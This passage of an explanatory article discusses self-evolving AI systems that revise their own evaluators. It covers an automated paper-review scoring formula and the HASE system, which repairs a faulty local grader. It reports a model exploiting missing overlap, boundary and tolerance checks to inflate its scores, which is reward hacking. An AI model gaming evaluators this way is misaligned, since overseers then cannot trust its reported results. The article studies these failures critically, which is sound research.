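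The difference was larger in paper writing, where the only score came from the reviewer. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of the new system's papers and 21.8% of the other system's. No human experts judged the papers, and one of the four reviewers came from the new system.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Evaluating variants to choose among them used between 65% and 70% of the tokens in the main searches, and each new grader has to score some of the old work again.

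The criteria can change, but the human labels in the anchor limit how far. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that graders can drift if the anchor is weak or biased. Even a good anchor holds graders to its own standard, so a grader that detected a flaw human reviewers usually miss would lose points for rejecting papers those reviewers had accepted.

To go beyond the anchor, the researchers added another source of pressure. After a replacement, the system collects the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewards new reviewers for rejecting them. The full score is

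Q = ½ × accuracy on accepted papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected papers + ¼ × share of the AI-written papers rejected

Suppose reviewer A correctly judges 90% of the accepted papers and 85% of the rejected ones, but rejects only 20% of the AI-written papers. Reviewer B correctly judges 75% of the accepted papers and 90% of the rejected ones, and rejects 80% of the AI-written papers. B scores 0.80 and A scores 0.71, even though B agrees with the human decisions less often.

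In the experiment, this produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, about 30%. The comparison system's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The new reviewer was less accurate on held-out human papers, at 80% compared with 88%. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, which nobody checked. The extra term assumes that the AI-written papers deserve rejection, so part of the standard now comes from the researchers' choice.

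### HASE: repairing a faulty evaluator

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes HASE, a system that repairs a grader when the grader makes a demonstrable mistake. A single small model, Qwen3-8B, can either submit a solution or edit certain parts of its harness. HASE also trains the model's weights, unlike loops that change only the harness.

HASE uses two evaluators. The local evaluator scores every solution during training, and the model can propose changes to it. The real-world evaluator is outside the model's reach, and HASE uses it only at intervals, as one might occasionally submit work to a public leaderboard. If the two evaluators give conflicting results for a solution, HASE adds it to a list of mismatches. An edit to the local evaluator earns a reward only if it resolves some of these mismatches. HASE adopts the edit only if the edited evaluator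 resolves more mismatches than the current one and still handles older cases correctly.

Luo, Huang and colleagues tested this on the problem of packing circles into a square. They began with a local evaluator that didn't check whether the circles overlapped or stuck out of the square. The model exploited this and got a score of 35.46, but the real-world evaluator gave the same solution zero. After HASE added both checks, both evaluators gave a score of 2.607.

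Later, the model found another gap. The repaired evaluator ignored overlaps of up to 10⁻⁸ to allow for rounding errors, but the task allowed only 10⁻¹². Again, a solution that used the difference scored well locally but got zero when scored outside. After a second repair, the search reached 2.635983, which matched the best result from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms.

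A second problem, placing 11 points in a triangle, went similarly. The model put points far outside the triangle until HASE added a boundary check. With the repaired evaluator but frozen model weights, the score leveled off at 0.022. When training continued, it reached 0.036. The repair stopped the false gains, but in this case most of the later progress also required changes to the model.

HASE relies on its real-world evaluator, which was always right in these experiments because a short program can check a geometry solution exactly. This also makes the experiments somewhat artificial, since the researchers could have used the correct program from the start. HASE would be more useful where real-world evaluation is slow or expensive, but such evaluation may also be less reliable. In an experiment on predicting stock returns, Luo, Huang and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed, and they describe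 some financial tests as too complex or risky to repair automatically.

Agreement between the two evaluators also covers only the solutions that HASE has sent to both. The first repair left the overlap gap open because no solution had yet exploited it. If HASE mostly sends high-scoring solutions for the outside check, a local evaluator that wrongly gives good solutions low scores could be even harder to correct. Luo, Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that HASE can edit only approved components, so its restrictions may reject useful changes that go further.

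Some researchers are trying to co-evolve execution and evaluation "without External Feedback", as the subtitle of *Verify by Doing* (2026) puts it. But Iacob and colleagues cite a study in which graders and agents' skills evolved together, and the graders depended on known answers to stay reliable.

For the online shop that sometimes charges customers twice, the test suite could serve as the local evaluator and the payment company's records as the real-world one. If a fix passed the tests but the records showed a double charge, the improver could add a test based on that order, but it would not be allowed to remove existing tests or alter the records. The tests could then improve without the agent deciding what counts as a correct payment. This feedback would be slow, however, because the records would reveal a missing test only after a customer had paid twice.
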